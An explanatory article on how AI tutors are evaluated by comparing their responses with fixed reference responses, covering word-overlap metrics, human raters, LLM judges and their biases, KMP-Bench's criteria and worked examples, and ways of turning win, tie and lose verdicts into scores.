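# Evaluating AI tutors by comparison with reference responses: how language-model judges work and where they err

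## Why compare a tutor's response with a reference response?

An AI tutor is a program, usually a large language model (LLM), that talks with a student to help them learn. Developers and researchers need to know whether one tutor teaches better than another. A common method is to take a tutor's response at a single moment in a conversation and compare it with a reference response, which is another response to the same student that stays fixed whichever tutor is being tested. A judge decides which response is better. Early studies used people as judges, but most evaluations now use another language model, called an LLM judge.

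An example shows why it helps to compare a tutor's response with a reference response. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) uses it to illustrate a scheme for labelling tutor responses. A student is simplifying an expression, and the tutor asks for 5 × 6. The student writes 50. The tutor replies that 5 × 10 is 50 but 5 × 6 is something else, and asks the student to try again. A second tutor might instead reply that 5 × 6 is 30 and ask what the whole expression comes to.

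Both responses are true, point out the mistake, and leave the student with something to do. The exercise's answer key gives 30, which is enough to show that the student was wrong but not which tutor did better, because both responses are consistent with it.

The first response provides a little scaffolding, which is help that lets a student take the next step themselves. It gives the student a fact to reason from (ten fives make 50, so six fives must make less) but leaves them to do the multiplication. The second response contains answer leakage, which means the tutor reveals an answer or key step that the student should have worked out. Most teachers would probably prefer the first response for that reason. But the lesson is about working through an expression from the inner parentheses outwards, and if the student wrote 50 by accident, supplying the 30 and returning to the parentheses might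 be the better use of their time.

So the choice depends on why the student wrote 50, which the tutor has to guess. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, worked for several months with four experienced mathematics teachers to find out how they make such guesses. The teachers first asked whether the student had guessed, misread the question, slipped, or had the right idea but not fully carried it through. They then chose a suitable strategy, such as a hint, a simpler question, a worked example or a minor correction. To test whether the choice matters, the researchers had the model GPT-4 respond to real mistakes by primary-school pupils. Human raters gave its responses an average score of 0.83 when it followed a teacher's diagnosis and strategy, 0.51 with no such guidance, and 0.26 when it followed a diagnosis and strategy drawn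 at random. A move that helps in one conversation can evidently do harm in another, and a general list of correct moves would not capture that.

Even telling a student the answer can be good tutoring. For *MathDial*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2023) recruited 91 people with teaching experience to tutor students simulated by a language model. These teachers mostly asked scaffolding questions, but they told more as a conversation went on and the student got stuck. They reported clearing up the student's confusion in almost 89% of conversations, about 75% mainly through scaffolding and about 14% by revealing most of the answer. Withholding the answer is also not enough to make someone a good tutor. In the data of Maurya and colleagues, novice human tutors withheld the answer in 80% of their responses but gave correct, relevant guidance in only 12%; a typical response told the student that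 this was a good try. Early chat models, by contrast, revealed the answer too often. When Macina and colleagues asked the ChatGPT of 2023 to act as a teacher, it revealed the solution 66% of the time.

### Why word overlap fails

Scoring a tutor's response by how many words it shares with a good teacher's response is unreliable, because two good responses may share hardly any. BLEU, a score devised for machine translation, measures this kind of overlap by counting how many of a text's words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in a reference text. It is quick and almost free to compute, and it has some justification in translation, where two good versions of a sentence tend to share many words. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) attributes the noisiness of such scores in tutoring to the lack of a single best teaching move at any given turn.

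The multiplication example shows how wrong a BLEU score can be. If the first tutor's response is the reference and a copy of it replaces "something else" with "30", eighteen of the copy's nineteen words still match. BLEU is therefore high, even though the response now reveals the answer. A different hint, "How many fives did you count to reach 50?", is sensible but shares only the words "you" and "50" with the reference, and no two-word sequence. Basic BLEU gives it a zero because it multiplies together the match rates for word sequences of different lengths.

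Newer scores match words less strictly, but the problem remains. BERTScore, for example, uses a language model's representations to pair words with similar meanings, whereas BLEU matches only identical words. *The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses* (Tack, Kochmar and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a competition that used BERTScore, held with the workshop on Building Educational Applications (BEA). Eight teams built systems to produce the teacher's next turn in English-language lessons held by chat, and the real teacher's turn served as the reference response. The organisers scored 273 such turns with BERTScore and with DialogRPT, a set of models that rate a reply without a reference, partly by predicting how many upvotes it would attract online.

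One team found that a program answering "Hello" to every student ranked first on BERTScore's precision component and on the upvote score. Another team submitted the same GPT-4 responses twice, once with and once without the label "teacher:" in front of each. The label raised the upvote score from 0.40 to 0.52 and the team's rank on that measure from sixth to first. A third team noticed that DialogRPT often scored complete answers above responses that helped the student find the answer, and so rewarded leakage. Tack and colleagues concluded that the existing automatic metrics could not reward teaching skill.

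Scoring by resemblance also has a flaw that better matching could not fix. The reference always gets the highest possible score, because nothing resembles it more closely than itself. If the teacher wrote a poor reference, a tutor that gives a better response can only lose marks for the difference.

### People as judges

Comparison removes that ceiling. In *The AI Teacher Test* (2022), Tack and Piech used real English lessons from the same collection of chats. They had two models, the chatbot Blender and OpenAI's GPT-3, respond at points where the teacher had responded. They then showed people the conversation with two of the three responses and asked which was more likely to come from a teacher, which showed a better understanding of the student, and which helped the student more. None of the responses, including the teacher's, counted as the correct one.

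After dropping seven raters who tended to pick the first or the second option regardless of its content, the researchers had 4,782 comparisons on 52 student turns. They analysed these with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response *i* a score α*ᵢ* and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at 1 / (1 + e^−(α*ᵢ* − α*ⱼ*)). On helping the student, the human teachers' responses scored on average 0.75 higher than Blender's and 0.93 higher than GPT-3's. With gaps of that size, a rater would pick the teacher's response over Blender's about 68% of the time and over GPT-3's about 72% of the time.

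The teachers were ahead overall, but their response had a negative strength in 22% to 31% of conversations, depending on the question. In one such conversation, the teacher wanted a word to follow "there is a lot of", and the student offered "excitement". Blender praised the word, used it in a sentence and asked for more. The teacher wrote "ok good!" and moved on to another gap-filling sentence, about the coronavirus. For helpfulness, Blender's response had a strength of 1.52 and the teacher's −0.61. Only two of Blender's sixteen words, "a" and "good", also appear in the teacher's response, so BLEU would have scored Blender's response near the bottom of its scale, even though people preferred it.

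The BEA organisers asked 298 raters who worked in education and training the same three questions about the top three systems in their automatic ranking. This time all three systems ranked above the teacher. Tack and colleagues suggest that the change of raters may explain the reversal, since the earlier study had not required a background in education, and some of the new raters complained about the teacher's typos and missing capitals. The systems had also changed, from Blender and a briefly instructed GPT-3 to later models with carefully designed prompts, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. In either case, raters can mark down a reference response for its spelling as well as its teaching.

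Human comparison is slow to repeat, and the number of pairs grows quickly as systems are added. For this reason, the organisers sent only the top three systems to human raters. Those three and a teacher made six pairs for each student turn, so with 273 turns and three raters per pair, the organisers needed 4,914 assessments. Raters need not be expensive. Tack and Piech paid 120 people £3.75 each, or £450 in all. But a developer who changes the tutor every week would have to find raters and £450 each time, and new raters may have different preferences.

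### Language models as judges

Developers of general chat assistants had run into the same problem, and in 2023 they began using a language model to make the comparison. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions, on subjects from creative writing to coding, most of which have no single right answer. The researchers gave GPT-4 a question and two assistants' answers and asked it to say which was better or declare a tie. An LLM judge consists of a general language model, a prompt that describes the assessment, and the text to assess. The judge can also write out its reasons for a reader to check. *FairJudge (2026)* describes the practice as an established way of evaluating models and lists later systems trained specifically for judging.

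Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. That result did much to spread the method, but it concerned what people like in an assistant, which is supposed to answer the question, while a tutor often has to hold the answer back. We need separate evidence on whether a model that judges assistants well also judges tutors well.

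Pairwise comparison means judging which of two responses is better. The alternative, pointwise scoring, means giving one response a score or label without comparing it with another. The BEA organisers used pointwise scoring when they returned to the subject two years later. Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*, had people label each tutor response "yes", "to some extent" or "no" on questions such as whether it identifies the student's mistake, and then invited teams to predict the labels automatically. These labels show what a response lacks, which a win in a pairwise comparison does not, but they are coarse. Both responses to the student who wrote 50 would presumably earn a "yes" for identifying the mistake, though one might identify it more clearly.

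Zheng and colleagues likewise say that separate scores can miss subtle differences and are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. The two approaches can also be combined. *JudgeBench (2024)* explains that a reward model scores each response separately, and the response with the higher score wins the comparison.

The drawback of pairwise comparison is the number of pairs. If every tutor is compared with every other, ten tutors make 45 pairs for each student turn, and an eleventh adds ten more. A fixed reference response reduces this to one pair per tutor. Outside tutoring, *Replacing Judges with Juries (2024)* describes a well-known test that uses this design, in which GPT-4 compares each model's output on 500 hard prompts with the output of one fixed baseline model. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver to Tutor*, use the same design in KMP-Bench,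 their benchmark for mathematics tutoring.

A reference response is different from a reference answer. In what Zheng and colleagues call reference-guided grading, the judge receives a correct solution to a problem, the reference answer, and checks other answers against it. A reference response is another reply to the student, which the tutor's response has to improve on. For the student who wrote 50, the reference answer is 30, and a tutor response that treats 35 as correct is wrong. The reference response might be the one that says 5 × 6 is something else, and a tutor response with different words and a different strategy may still be better. An evaluation can use both, giving the judge the 30 so that it does not have to rely on its own arithmetic. The risk is that the judge treats the reference response as an answer key and marks the tutor's response down for departing from it, which would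 repeat BLEU's fault at a higher cost.

Comparison by a language-model judge is faster, cheaper and easier to repeat than human rating. A developer can run thousands of comparisons without recruiting anyone, and can test a later tutor with the same student turns, reference responses, prompt and judge. Macina and colleagues complain that human evaluation yields a snapshot of current models to which nobody can later add a new one. However, a judge may make the same mistake every time. Three kinds of error have drawn particular attention: position bias, a tendency to prefer a response because of its place in the prompt; verbosity bias, a tendency to prefer a longer response when the extra text adds no quality; and self-preference, a tendency to prefer text that the judge itself or a similar model wrote.

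## How is a single comparison carried out?

Shi and colleagues built KMP-Dialogue, the part of KMP-Bench that tests tutoring in conversation, from about 4,600 written dialogues on school mathematics from kindergarten to grade 8 (roughly ages 5 to 14). To make a comparison, they cut a dialogue off just before the tutor speaks, tell the model being tested what kind of turn to write, and collect its response. A judge then compares that response with the tutor's turn from the original dialogue.

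### Setting up the test case

A language model first planned each dialogue as a tutoring session around a mathematics problem, with a tutor persona, a student profile, learning objectives and a list of actions for each side. It also assigned one or two of six teaching principles to each of the tutor's actions. People checked the plans, and a language model then wrote them out as conversations, which average 9.3 exchanges and about 40 words per turn.

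The researchers cut each conversation at one of the tutor's turns and keep everything up to the student's last message. The turn they removed becomes the reference response, and they never show it to the model under test. A language model helps them discard cases that would test little.

The model sees the conversation so far and a short set of instructions that another language model has written for that case. The instructions describe the persona, the student and the learning objectives, and name one or more principles that the next turn should follow. For instance, they might give the model the persona of a patient tutor, describe the student as confident with fractions, and call for the next turn to set a challenge.

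The teachers who worked with Wang and colleagues had to choose their own strategy. KMP-Dialogue specifies the strategy, so the model only has to carry it out well. This makes the comparison fairer, because the tutor response and the reference response are based on the same strategy. But a tutor that does well under these conditions might still choose a poor strategy when none is given.

### The principles and the criteria

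The six principles come from *Making Every Lesson Count*, a book for classroom teachers by Allison and Tharby (2015). Shi and colleagues convert each principle into a type of tutoring turn, and some types are much more common in their test cases than others.

| Principle | What the tutor does | Share of target principles |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Tells the student specifically how they did and how to improve | 35.8% |
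| Questioning | Asks questions that prompt or check the student's thinking | 17.5% |
| Explanation | Makes a concept, procedure or reason clear | 16.1% |
| Practice | Gives the student a task on which to use what they know | 15.4% |
| Challenge | Sets a task or question hard enough to make the student think | 10.4% |
| Modelling | Demonstrates a method for the student to follow | 4.8% |

Feedback is a target more than seven times as often as Modelling, so a tutor's result on Modelling rests on far fewer responses.

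The principles also work slightly differently in the benchmark than in the classroom. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Why you should read*, a short guide to the book, describes them as six interacting parts of teaching. Explanation gives students new knowledge, modelling shows them how to apply it, and practice allows their memory to develop. Challenge is meant to give students high expectations of what they can achieve, which seems likely to take a whole term. In KMP-Dialogue, a tutor has one turn to provide challenge and usually does so by setting a harder problem.

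The judge works through a list of criteria, each defining one aspect of quality. Four general criteria apply to every response, and each of the six principles, such as Feedback or Modelling, adds three more, for a total of 22. The judge uses only the general criteria and those for the turn's target principles, so it gives seven verdicts when there is one target principle and ten when there are two. It also gives an overall verdict on the whole response.

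Shi and colleagues drew up the criteria with help from experts and a language model, and print four in full. The two general criteria are which response follows more sensibly from the conversation and better serves the learning objectives, and which keeps more closely to the tutor's persona and teaching style. The other two belong to Practice and cover how relevant the practice task is to what the student has just learned and whether its difficulty is right.

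Each printed criterion breaks down into five or six narrower questions. On difficulty, for example, the judge considers which task better matches the student's current level, which is less likely to be frustrating or trivial, and which the student is better able to do alone. The judge uses all of these questions to compare the two responses, not to decide whether either is good enough, so a weak response can win against a weaker reference.

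The judge also has to consult the instructions and the conversation to answer the questions, so the same question can set different standards in different cases. For example, a blunt explanation may suit a tutor whose persona favours direct instruction but count against one who is supposed to guide by asking questions.

The printed criteria overlap considerably. The learning objectives appear in the general criterion on coherence and again in both Practice criteria. The student's level appears under coherence and under difficulty. A tutor that sets a practice problem that is far too hard could therefore lose on two or more criteria for a single fault. This makes the seven verdicts weaker evidence than seven independent observations would be.

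### What the judge reads and writes

The judge is Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model. Its prompt begins by casting it as an exceptionally critical evaluator of mathematics teaching, and then supplies four inputs:

1. the instructions that the tutor model received;
2. the conversation, up to the student's last message;
3. the tutor response;
4. the reference response.

The definitions of the general criteria follow, and then those for the target principles.

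For each criterion, the judge has to write an analysis before it gives a verdict. The analysis should compare the two responses and cite specific details from them. A language model generates text piece by piece, with each piece depending on what it has already written, so an analysis written first can affect the verdict, while one written afterwards could do little except defend it. Even with the analysis first, the stated reasons may not be the ones that determined the verdict. The prompt also presents all the criteria together, so a strong impression from the first analysis may influence the later ones.

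The verdict always describes the tutor response. "Win" means the tutor response is better on that criterion, and "lose" means the reference response is better. "Tie" means the judge can find no real difference in quality, either because the two responses do nearly the same thing or because their strengths and weaknesses balance exactly. The judge must explain which reason applies, and can't just write that both responses are good.

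The prompt strongly discourages ties. It tells the judge to assume that one response is probably better and to look for the difference. The judge may not declare a tie if either response has even a slight edge that it can explain, because a benchmark full of ties would make it hard to tell which tutor is best. But sometimes two responses are about equally good, and a teacher would be happy with either. The judge still has to pick a winner, and the closer the responses are in quality, the more easily something irrelevant can decide the result.

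The prompt instructs the judge not to favour a response for being longer or shorter, unless a criterion is about conciseness or completeness. This is a sensible instruction, but the judge may not follow it.

The overall verdict is a separate decision about the response as a whole. The printed prompt contains no formula for deriving it from the other verdicts, so it need not match the majority of them. A response could win on four of seven criteria and still lose overall if the judge gave more weight to one of its failures than to the other results.

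The presentation of the two responses could also affect the result. The tutor response always comes first, and labels identify which response is which. The prompt describes the reference as an expert-crafted or high-quality response designed to exemplify effective teaching, but a language model wrote it from a plan that people had checked. This description could bias the judge toward the reference, whatever the response contains. The people who later checked a sample of the verdicts saw the same kind of pair without labels. An evaluator could easily do the same for the model judge by calling the responses A and B.

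### A worked example

In one of the paper's examples, a student has just correctly solved a problem on the order of operations, the rules for which part of a calculation to do first. The student says it was fun and asks for a harder one, and the tutor's instructions are to provide a more difficult challenge.

The tutor model, DeepSeek-V3, set this problem:

(5 + 3)² ÷ 4 − 6 × 2 + 10 ÷ 5

It then listed the rules in order: parentheses, exponents, multiplication and division from left to right, addition and subtraction from left to right. It finished with a hint that the answer is an integer between 0 and 10. The reference response set a different problem:

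2 × (3 + 2³) − 4² ÷ 2

It listed no rules but gave five possible answers: 4, 6, 8, 10 and 14. The correct answers to the two problems are 6 and 14.

Shi and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's loss to the support it gave, which removed much of the challenge from a problem that was otherwise hard enough. The tutor wrote out the rules that the student was supposed to remember and apply unaided. That list might have been good scaffolding for a student who was stuck, but this student had just succeeded and was asking for more.

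With Challenge as the only target, the judge would also have given verdicts on seven separate criteria. The paper does not publish these verdicts, so the examples here are illustrative. The judge might declare a tie on coherence, since both responses give the student the harder problem they asked for. DeepSeek-V3 might win on persona if the instructions described a patient and encouraging tutor, because it told the student to take their time. It would probably lose on any Challenge criterion about how much thinking the task leaves to the student. A judge could reasonably treat that loss as decisive, because the purpose of the turn was to set a challenge.

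However, the paper's explanation is a little unfair to DeepSeek-V3. It criticizes the hint about the answer's range and says that the reference offers no hints. But a list of five answers is also a hint, and it leaves fewer possibilities than the range does, which contains nine integers between 0 and 10, or eleven including both ends. The real difference in support is the list of rules.

The problems themselves also differ in a way the paper does not discuss. Suppose a student handles the parentheses and exponents correctly but then works from left to right, ignoring the other rules. On DeepSeek-V3's problem, the student calculates 64 ÷ 4 = 16, 16 − 6 = 10, 10 × 2 = 20, 20 + 10 = 30, and 30 ÷ 5 = 6. This answer is correct, even though the student has made the mistake the lesson is meant to prevent. On the reference problem, the same student calculates 22 − 16 = 6 and 6 ÷ 2 = 3, which is not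 among the five choices, so the student finds out that something is wrong.

The reference problem also has a weakness. A student who reads 2³ as 2 × 3 and 4² as 4 × 2 will calculate 18 − 4 and still get the correct answer, 14, while the same misreading on DeepSeek-V3's problem gives −6. But the lesson is about the order of operations, so catching the student who works from left to right seems more important. That is a better argument for the verdict against DeepSeek-V3 than the one in the paper, and the verdict is probably right. A judge would only find this argument by working through the sums as a confused student might.

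### What the losing responses got wrong

Shi and colleagues sorted all 676 responses by DeepSeek-V3 that lost overall into six kinds of error by hand. Flawed scaffolding was the most common, at 32.5%, and included giving too little or too much help. In 25.8% of the losses, the tutor took a different action from the one in its instructions. In another 23.4%, it avoided the action by asking a vague question, such as whether the student would like to try another problem. It chose an unsuitable problem, example or explanation in 11.0%, and was generic or impersonal in 2.4%. Factual errors accounted for 4.8%, or about 32 responses.

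The tutor seldom lost because of its mathematics. Substitution and vague questioning together make up 49.2% of the losses, and both are failures to follow the instructions, so the losses do not necessarily show that the teaching was bad.

In the paper's example of vague questioning, a student has just understood how to write a word problem as *x*/6 + 7 = 19. The tutor's instructions are to model the solution. DeepSeek-V3 praised the student, suggested solving the equation together, explained that the first step would be to subtract 7 from both sides, and asked whether the student would like to try it. The reference response solved the equation, giving *x* = 72, and left the student to calculate 6 × 72 + 7.

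If the target had been Questioning, DeepSeek-V3's response might well have won, and the reference would have looked like answer leakage. But the target was Modelling, so DeepSeek-V3 lost for leaving the student a step that it was supposed to demonstrate. In the order-of-operations example, it lost for the opposite reason, because it supplied something the student was supposed to recall. The two verdicts are consistent, and a developer who tells a tutor to demonstrate a method has good reason to want a demonstration. But nearly half of the errors are failures to follow an instruction, and these failures do not show that the student would have learned more from the reference response.

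How much help the winning response gives also varies from case to case. In an example about a cube inside a sphere, both responses tell the student that the cube's diagonal is the sphere's diameter. DeepSeek-V3 then asks how to find the sphere's surface area from its diameter. The reference first points out that the diameter gives the radius and the radius gives the area, and then asks for the formula. The reference, which gives more help, won, and the paper criticises DeepSeek-V3's question as too broad.

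Some of the paper's explanations are open to dispute. One example asks for the probability of drawing one apple and one banana in two draws from a basket of three apples, two bananas and an orange. DeepSeek-V3 counted combinations. Of the 15 possible pairs, 6 have one apple and one banana, so the probability is 6/15, or 2/5. The reference response got the same answer by adding the probability of drawing an apple then a banana to that of drawing a banana then an apple. The paper classes combinations as too abstract for a student at this stage, but this student had just used the combination formula on a simpler problem and heard an explanation of why it works. Another teacher might have thought it natural to continue using it.

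In the example of a factual error, DeepSeek-V3's response deserved to lose. The letter A stands for the missing first digit of the number A74, and the student has to find the largest A for which dividing that number by 5 leaves a remainder of 4 and a quotient with only two digits. The answer is 4, because 474 is 5 × 94 + 4 and the next candidate, 574, has a three-digit quotient. DeepSeek-V3 arrived at 474, began to doubt it because 474 does not divide exactly by 5, and ended by telling the student that no such number exists.

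The reference response is also wrong, though less obviously. It takes 99 as the largest two-digit quotient, calculates 5 × 99 + 4 = 499, and concludes that A74 is 499, so A must be 4. But 499 does not end in 74. Although 4 is the right digit, a student who copied the method could easily go wrong on the next problem. The paper nevertheless calls this solution mathematically correct. It also lists as one of DeepSeek-V3's mistakes the true statement that every number of the form A74 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. If researchers can make these mistakes when choosing an example to publish, a judge told to expect an exemplary reference may make them too.

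The error shares also describe only the responses that lost. A response with the same faults would have won against a worse reference, and would then not have been counted.

### Judging whole conversations instead

Because the dialogue stops at the tutor's turn, the comparison doesn't show how the student would have replied. Some evaluations avoid this problem by comparing whole conversations. For *LearnLM* (2024), which describes a tutoring model that Google adapted from Gemini 1.5 Pro, experts in teaching played students and talked to several AI tutors. Experts then compared the conversations in pairs, with about three experts to a pair, and judged which tutor had tutored better, among other things. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), educators also compared two tutors after whole conversations, without knowing which models they were. One remarked that they had not realised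 how intimidating the first tutor was until they used the second. An impression like that builds up over several turns, so a comparison of single turns would probably miss it.

However, a judgement on a whole conversation can hide mistakes within it. Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues (2026), in *SIT-Eval*, give the example of a tutor that leads the student to the right answer but reveals solutions too early or ignores misconceptions on the way. They also have doubts about fixed dialogues, in which a tutor model has to continue a conversation it did not conduct. The earlier turns may affect its response in ways that are hard to predict. Collections of natural dialogue also contain few examples of unusual situations.

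Their alternative is to have a language model play the student live. At each turn it acts out one of nine kinds of behaviour, such as getting distracted or demanding the answer, chosen with equal probability. A judge then decides only whether the tutor's reply follows whichever of twelve rules apply to that situation, without using a reference response. This method still assesses each turn, while letting the tutor's earlier turns affect the rest of the conversation. But two tutors will soon be having different conversations, so their replies can no longer be compared as answers to the same student. In KMP-Dialogue they can, because every tutor continues the same conversation from the same point.

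## How do win, tie and lose verdicts become a score?

Each comparison in KMP-Dialogue produces an overall verdict and seven or ten verdicts on separate criteria. To find out which tutor is better, an evaluator has to combine thousands of these verdicts into a single number. The usual choice is a win rate, the share of comparisons that the tutor response wins. This is simple to calculate, except that the evaluator must decide how to count ties.

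### Three ways to count a tie

Suppose a tutor wins 40 comparisons, ties 40 and loses 20. Its win rate depends on what happens to the ties:

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A tie counts as nothing | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| A tie counts as half a win | (40 + 20) / 100 | 60% |
| Ties are dropped | 40 / 60 | 67% |

The tutor won twice as often as it lost, but someone who saw only the 40% might conclude that it was worse than the reference. When ties count as nothing, a tutor exactly as good as the reference scores less than 50%, and if the two tied 40% of the time, it would score 30%. Under the other two treatments, an equally good tutor always scores 50%.

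The choice can also change which tutor ranks first. A second tutor with 50 wins, 10 ties and 40 losses scores 50% to the first tutor's 40% if ties count as zero. The first tutor ranks higher if ties count as half a win (60% to 55%) or if they are dropped (67% to 56%).

Counting a tie as half a win ensures that the two sides' win rates add up to 100%. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, defines the win rate this way and describes it as the probability that one system beats another on a random prompt, with ties counted as half. Because ties add to the win rate, the tutor with a win rate of 60% won only 40 of its 100 comparisons and tied another 40.

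Dropping ties discards evidence that two systems are close. In a small public dataset that Sood analysed, the judge gave equal scores in 12 of 14 comparisons between a system and a clone of it, but in only 2 of 20 comparisons with a deliberately unhelpful system.

It is safest to publish the numbers of wins, ties and losses, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they prefer. Shi and colleagues give win rates only as percentages and don't explain how they treat ties. Their treatment of ties probably makes little difference to the win rate on the overall verdict. DeepSeek-V3 won 84.6% of its comparisons and lost 676. If there was one comparison for each of the benchmark's roughly 4,600 dialogues, it lost about 14.7%, which leaves only about 1% for ties. The judge's prompt discourages ties, and this seems to have worked. Ties may be more common on the separate criteria, for which the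 paper doesn't give the number of losses.

### KMP-Dialogue's composite score

Shi and colleagues tested 19 models. These are the results for nine of them, as percentages:

| Tutor model | Composite | Overall verdict | General criteria | Feedback | Questioning | Explanation | Practice | Challenge | Modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.1 | 84.6 | 71.6 | 70.8 | 83.9 | 81.5 | 69.6 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
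| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5 | 87.1 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 69.1 | 80.0 | 71.2 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 58.6 | 74.8 | 58.9 | 63.9 | 73.5 | 42.7 | 67.6 | 77.3 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.3 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 52.4 | 54.0 | 77.3 | 60.7 | 50.5 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 48.2 | 60.7 | 44.5 | 41.3 | 59.9 | 62.2 | 47.5 | 43.4 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.1 | 58.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 | 50.8 | 49.9 | 42.2 | 51.1 | 34.2 |
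| KMP-LM-7B | 37.0 | 40.4 | 35.1 | 36.1 | 43.0 | 47.0 | 39.8 | 29.3 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 30.8 | 31.0 | 27.1 | 23.7 | 29.5 | 51.3 | 33.9 | 25.6 | 42.9 |
| SocraticLM | 18.5 | 21.2 | 15.4 | 17.8 | 27.3 | 25.0 | 21.4 | 17.0 | 21.0 |

Most of these models have long been superseded, so the table is more useful for understanding the scoring than for choosing a tutor. It also shows that skill at mathematics is not enough to make a model a good tutor. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a version of Qwen2.5-72B specialised for mathematics, scores far below the general model. Shi and colleagues trained KMP-LM-7B, a small mathematics model, on 150,000 tutoring dialogues. The training helped, but a general Qwen model of the same size scored 54.7 without it.

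The composite is the average of two numbers: the win rate on the four general criteria, and the mean of the win rates on the six principles. For GPT-4o, the mean of the six principles is

(41.3 + 59.9 + 62.2 + 47.5 + 43.4 + 57.5) / 6 = 52.0

and the composite is (44.5 + 52.0) / 2 = 48.2.

This formula gives each general criterion an eighth of the total weight and each principle a twelfth, which is split among the principle's three criteria. A general criterion, such as keeping to the tutor's persona, therefore counts four and a half times as much as one under a principle, such as the difficulty of a practice task.

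Weighting the principles equally can change which tutor scores higher. LearnLM 2.0 Flash wins only 24.9% of its verdicts on Modelling, and its mean over the six principles is 58.3, against 61.1 for Qwen2.5-72B. But Modelling is the rarest target principle in Shi and colleagues' test cases. If each principle were weighted by its share of the cases, LearnLM would lead by 62.3 to 58.7.

Both weightings have merit. Equal weights keep the composite from depending on the mix of principles in the dialogues, which a language model chose when it planned them. There is no reason to think that students need the principles in the same proportions, and a tutor that demonstrates methods badly has a serious weakness even if it rarely has to demonstrate one. But equal weights also let a few Modelling cases affect the composite as much as many more Feedback cases, and the smaller sample is noisier. A developer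 would do better to choose weights for the tutor's intended use, perhaps after asking teachers what matters most.

The weighting determines which model comes first. DeepSeek-V3 leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.8 points on the general criteria, and Claude leads by 0.6 points on the mean of the principles. DeepSeek-V3 comes first when each has half the weight, but Claude would come first if the general criteria had less than a quarter of the weight. Claude comes first on the overall verdict.

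### Why the overall verdict differs from the criteria

Gemini 2.0 Flash wins 58.5% of its overall verdicts, but only 38.0% of those on the general criteria and at most 51.1% on any of the principles. No weighted average of the seven category figures could reach 58.5%, so the gap can't be explained only by the judge giving some categories more weight than others.

Ties might explain it. A response could win on three criteria, tie on three and lose on one. A judge would reasonably declare it the overall winner, but its win rate on the criteria is only 43% if ties count as zero.

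Overall and criterion win rates can also differ without any ties. If a tutor won on four criteria out of seven in every dialogue, and the overall verdict always matched the majority of criteria, the tutor would win 100% of the overall verdicts but 57% of the criterion verdicts. This effect should work against weak tutors, since one that won on three criteria out of seven every time would lose every overall verdict.

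The published results don't show that reversal. All 19 models, including the weakest, have a higher win rate on the overall verdict than on the general criteria. SocraticLM, for example, has 21.2% on the overall verdict and 15.4% on the general criteria. Counting ties as zero would produce this pattern, because it lowers the criterion scores of strong and weak tutors alike. So would a judge that was more generous to the tutor response when judging it as a whole. The paper's tables give no tie rates, so it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

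### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate measures a tutor's quality only relative to the reference responses, so a mediocre tutor can win 90% of its comparisons if the references are bad enough. Sood points out that a narrow win counts the same as a large one, and that win rates are not enough on their own when a system must meet an absolute safety threshold. For example, a tutor that told one student in twenty something false could still have an excellent win rate.

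The ranking of several systems may change with the reference. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 general assistants, using each in turn as the fixed baseline. Only 20% of the assistants kept the same rank in all 20 rankings.

A reference that is much stronger or weaker than the tutors also hides the differences between them. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with 22 models and 750 prompts. The strongest model, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave no information about which of the others was better. The same problem occurs when the reference is so weak that nearly every tutor wins and scores are close to 100%.

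Win rates against a reference also don't necessarily show which of two tutors would win if a judge compared them directly. Suppose tutor A does slightly better than the reference with 60 of 100 students and fails badly with the other 40. Tutor B does much better than the reference with 40 of A's 60 students and falls just short of it with everyone else. A's win rate is 60% and B's is 40%. But if a judge compared the two directly, B would win with the 40 students it taught very well and the 40 that A failed, for a win rate of 80%.

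The judge in that example is perfectly consistent, but real judges sometimes prefer one response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo responses from three assistants of similar ability, its preferences were inconsistent in this general way on 8.5% of prompts, compared with 20.9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge. Averaging over many prompts removed the outright cycles but not every discrepancy. As a contestant, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have won about 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

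### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, which Tack and Piech applied to individual responses, can also rank whole tutors. It gives each tutor *i* a positive strength π*ᵢ*, and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at

P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

This is the same formula as before, with π*ᵢ* = e^α*ᵢ*. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. If the reference has a strength of 1, a tutor with a strength of 1.5 beats it 60% of the time, and one with a strength of 4 beats it 80% of the time. The model predicts that the second tutor would beat the first in 73% of direct comparisons (4 / 5.5).

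Under the formula, differences in strength also have less effect on a win rate that is already high. Raising a tutor's strength by half increases a 50% win rate to 60%, but a 90% win rate only to 93%.

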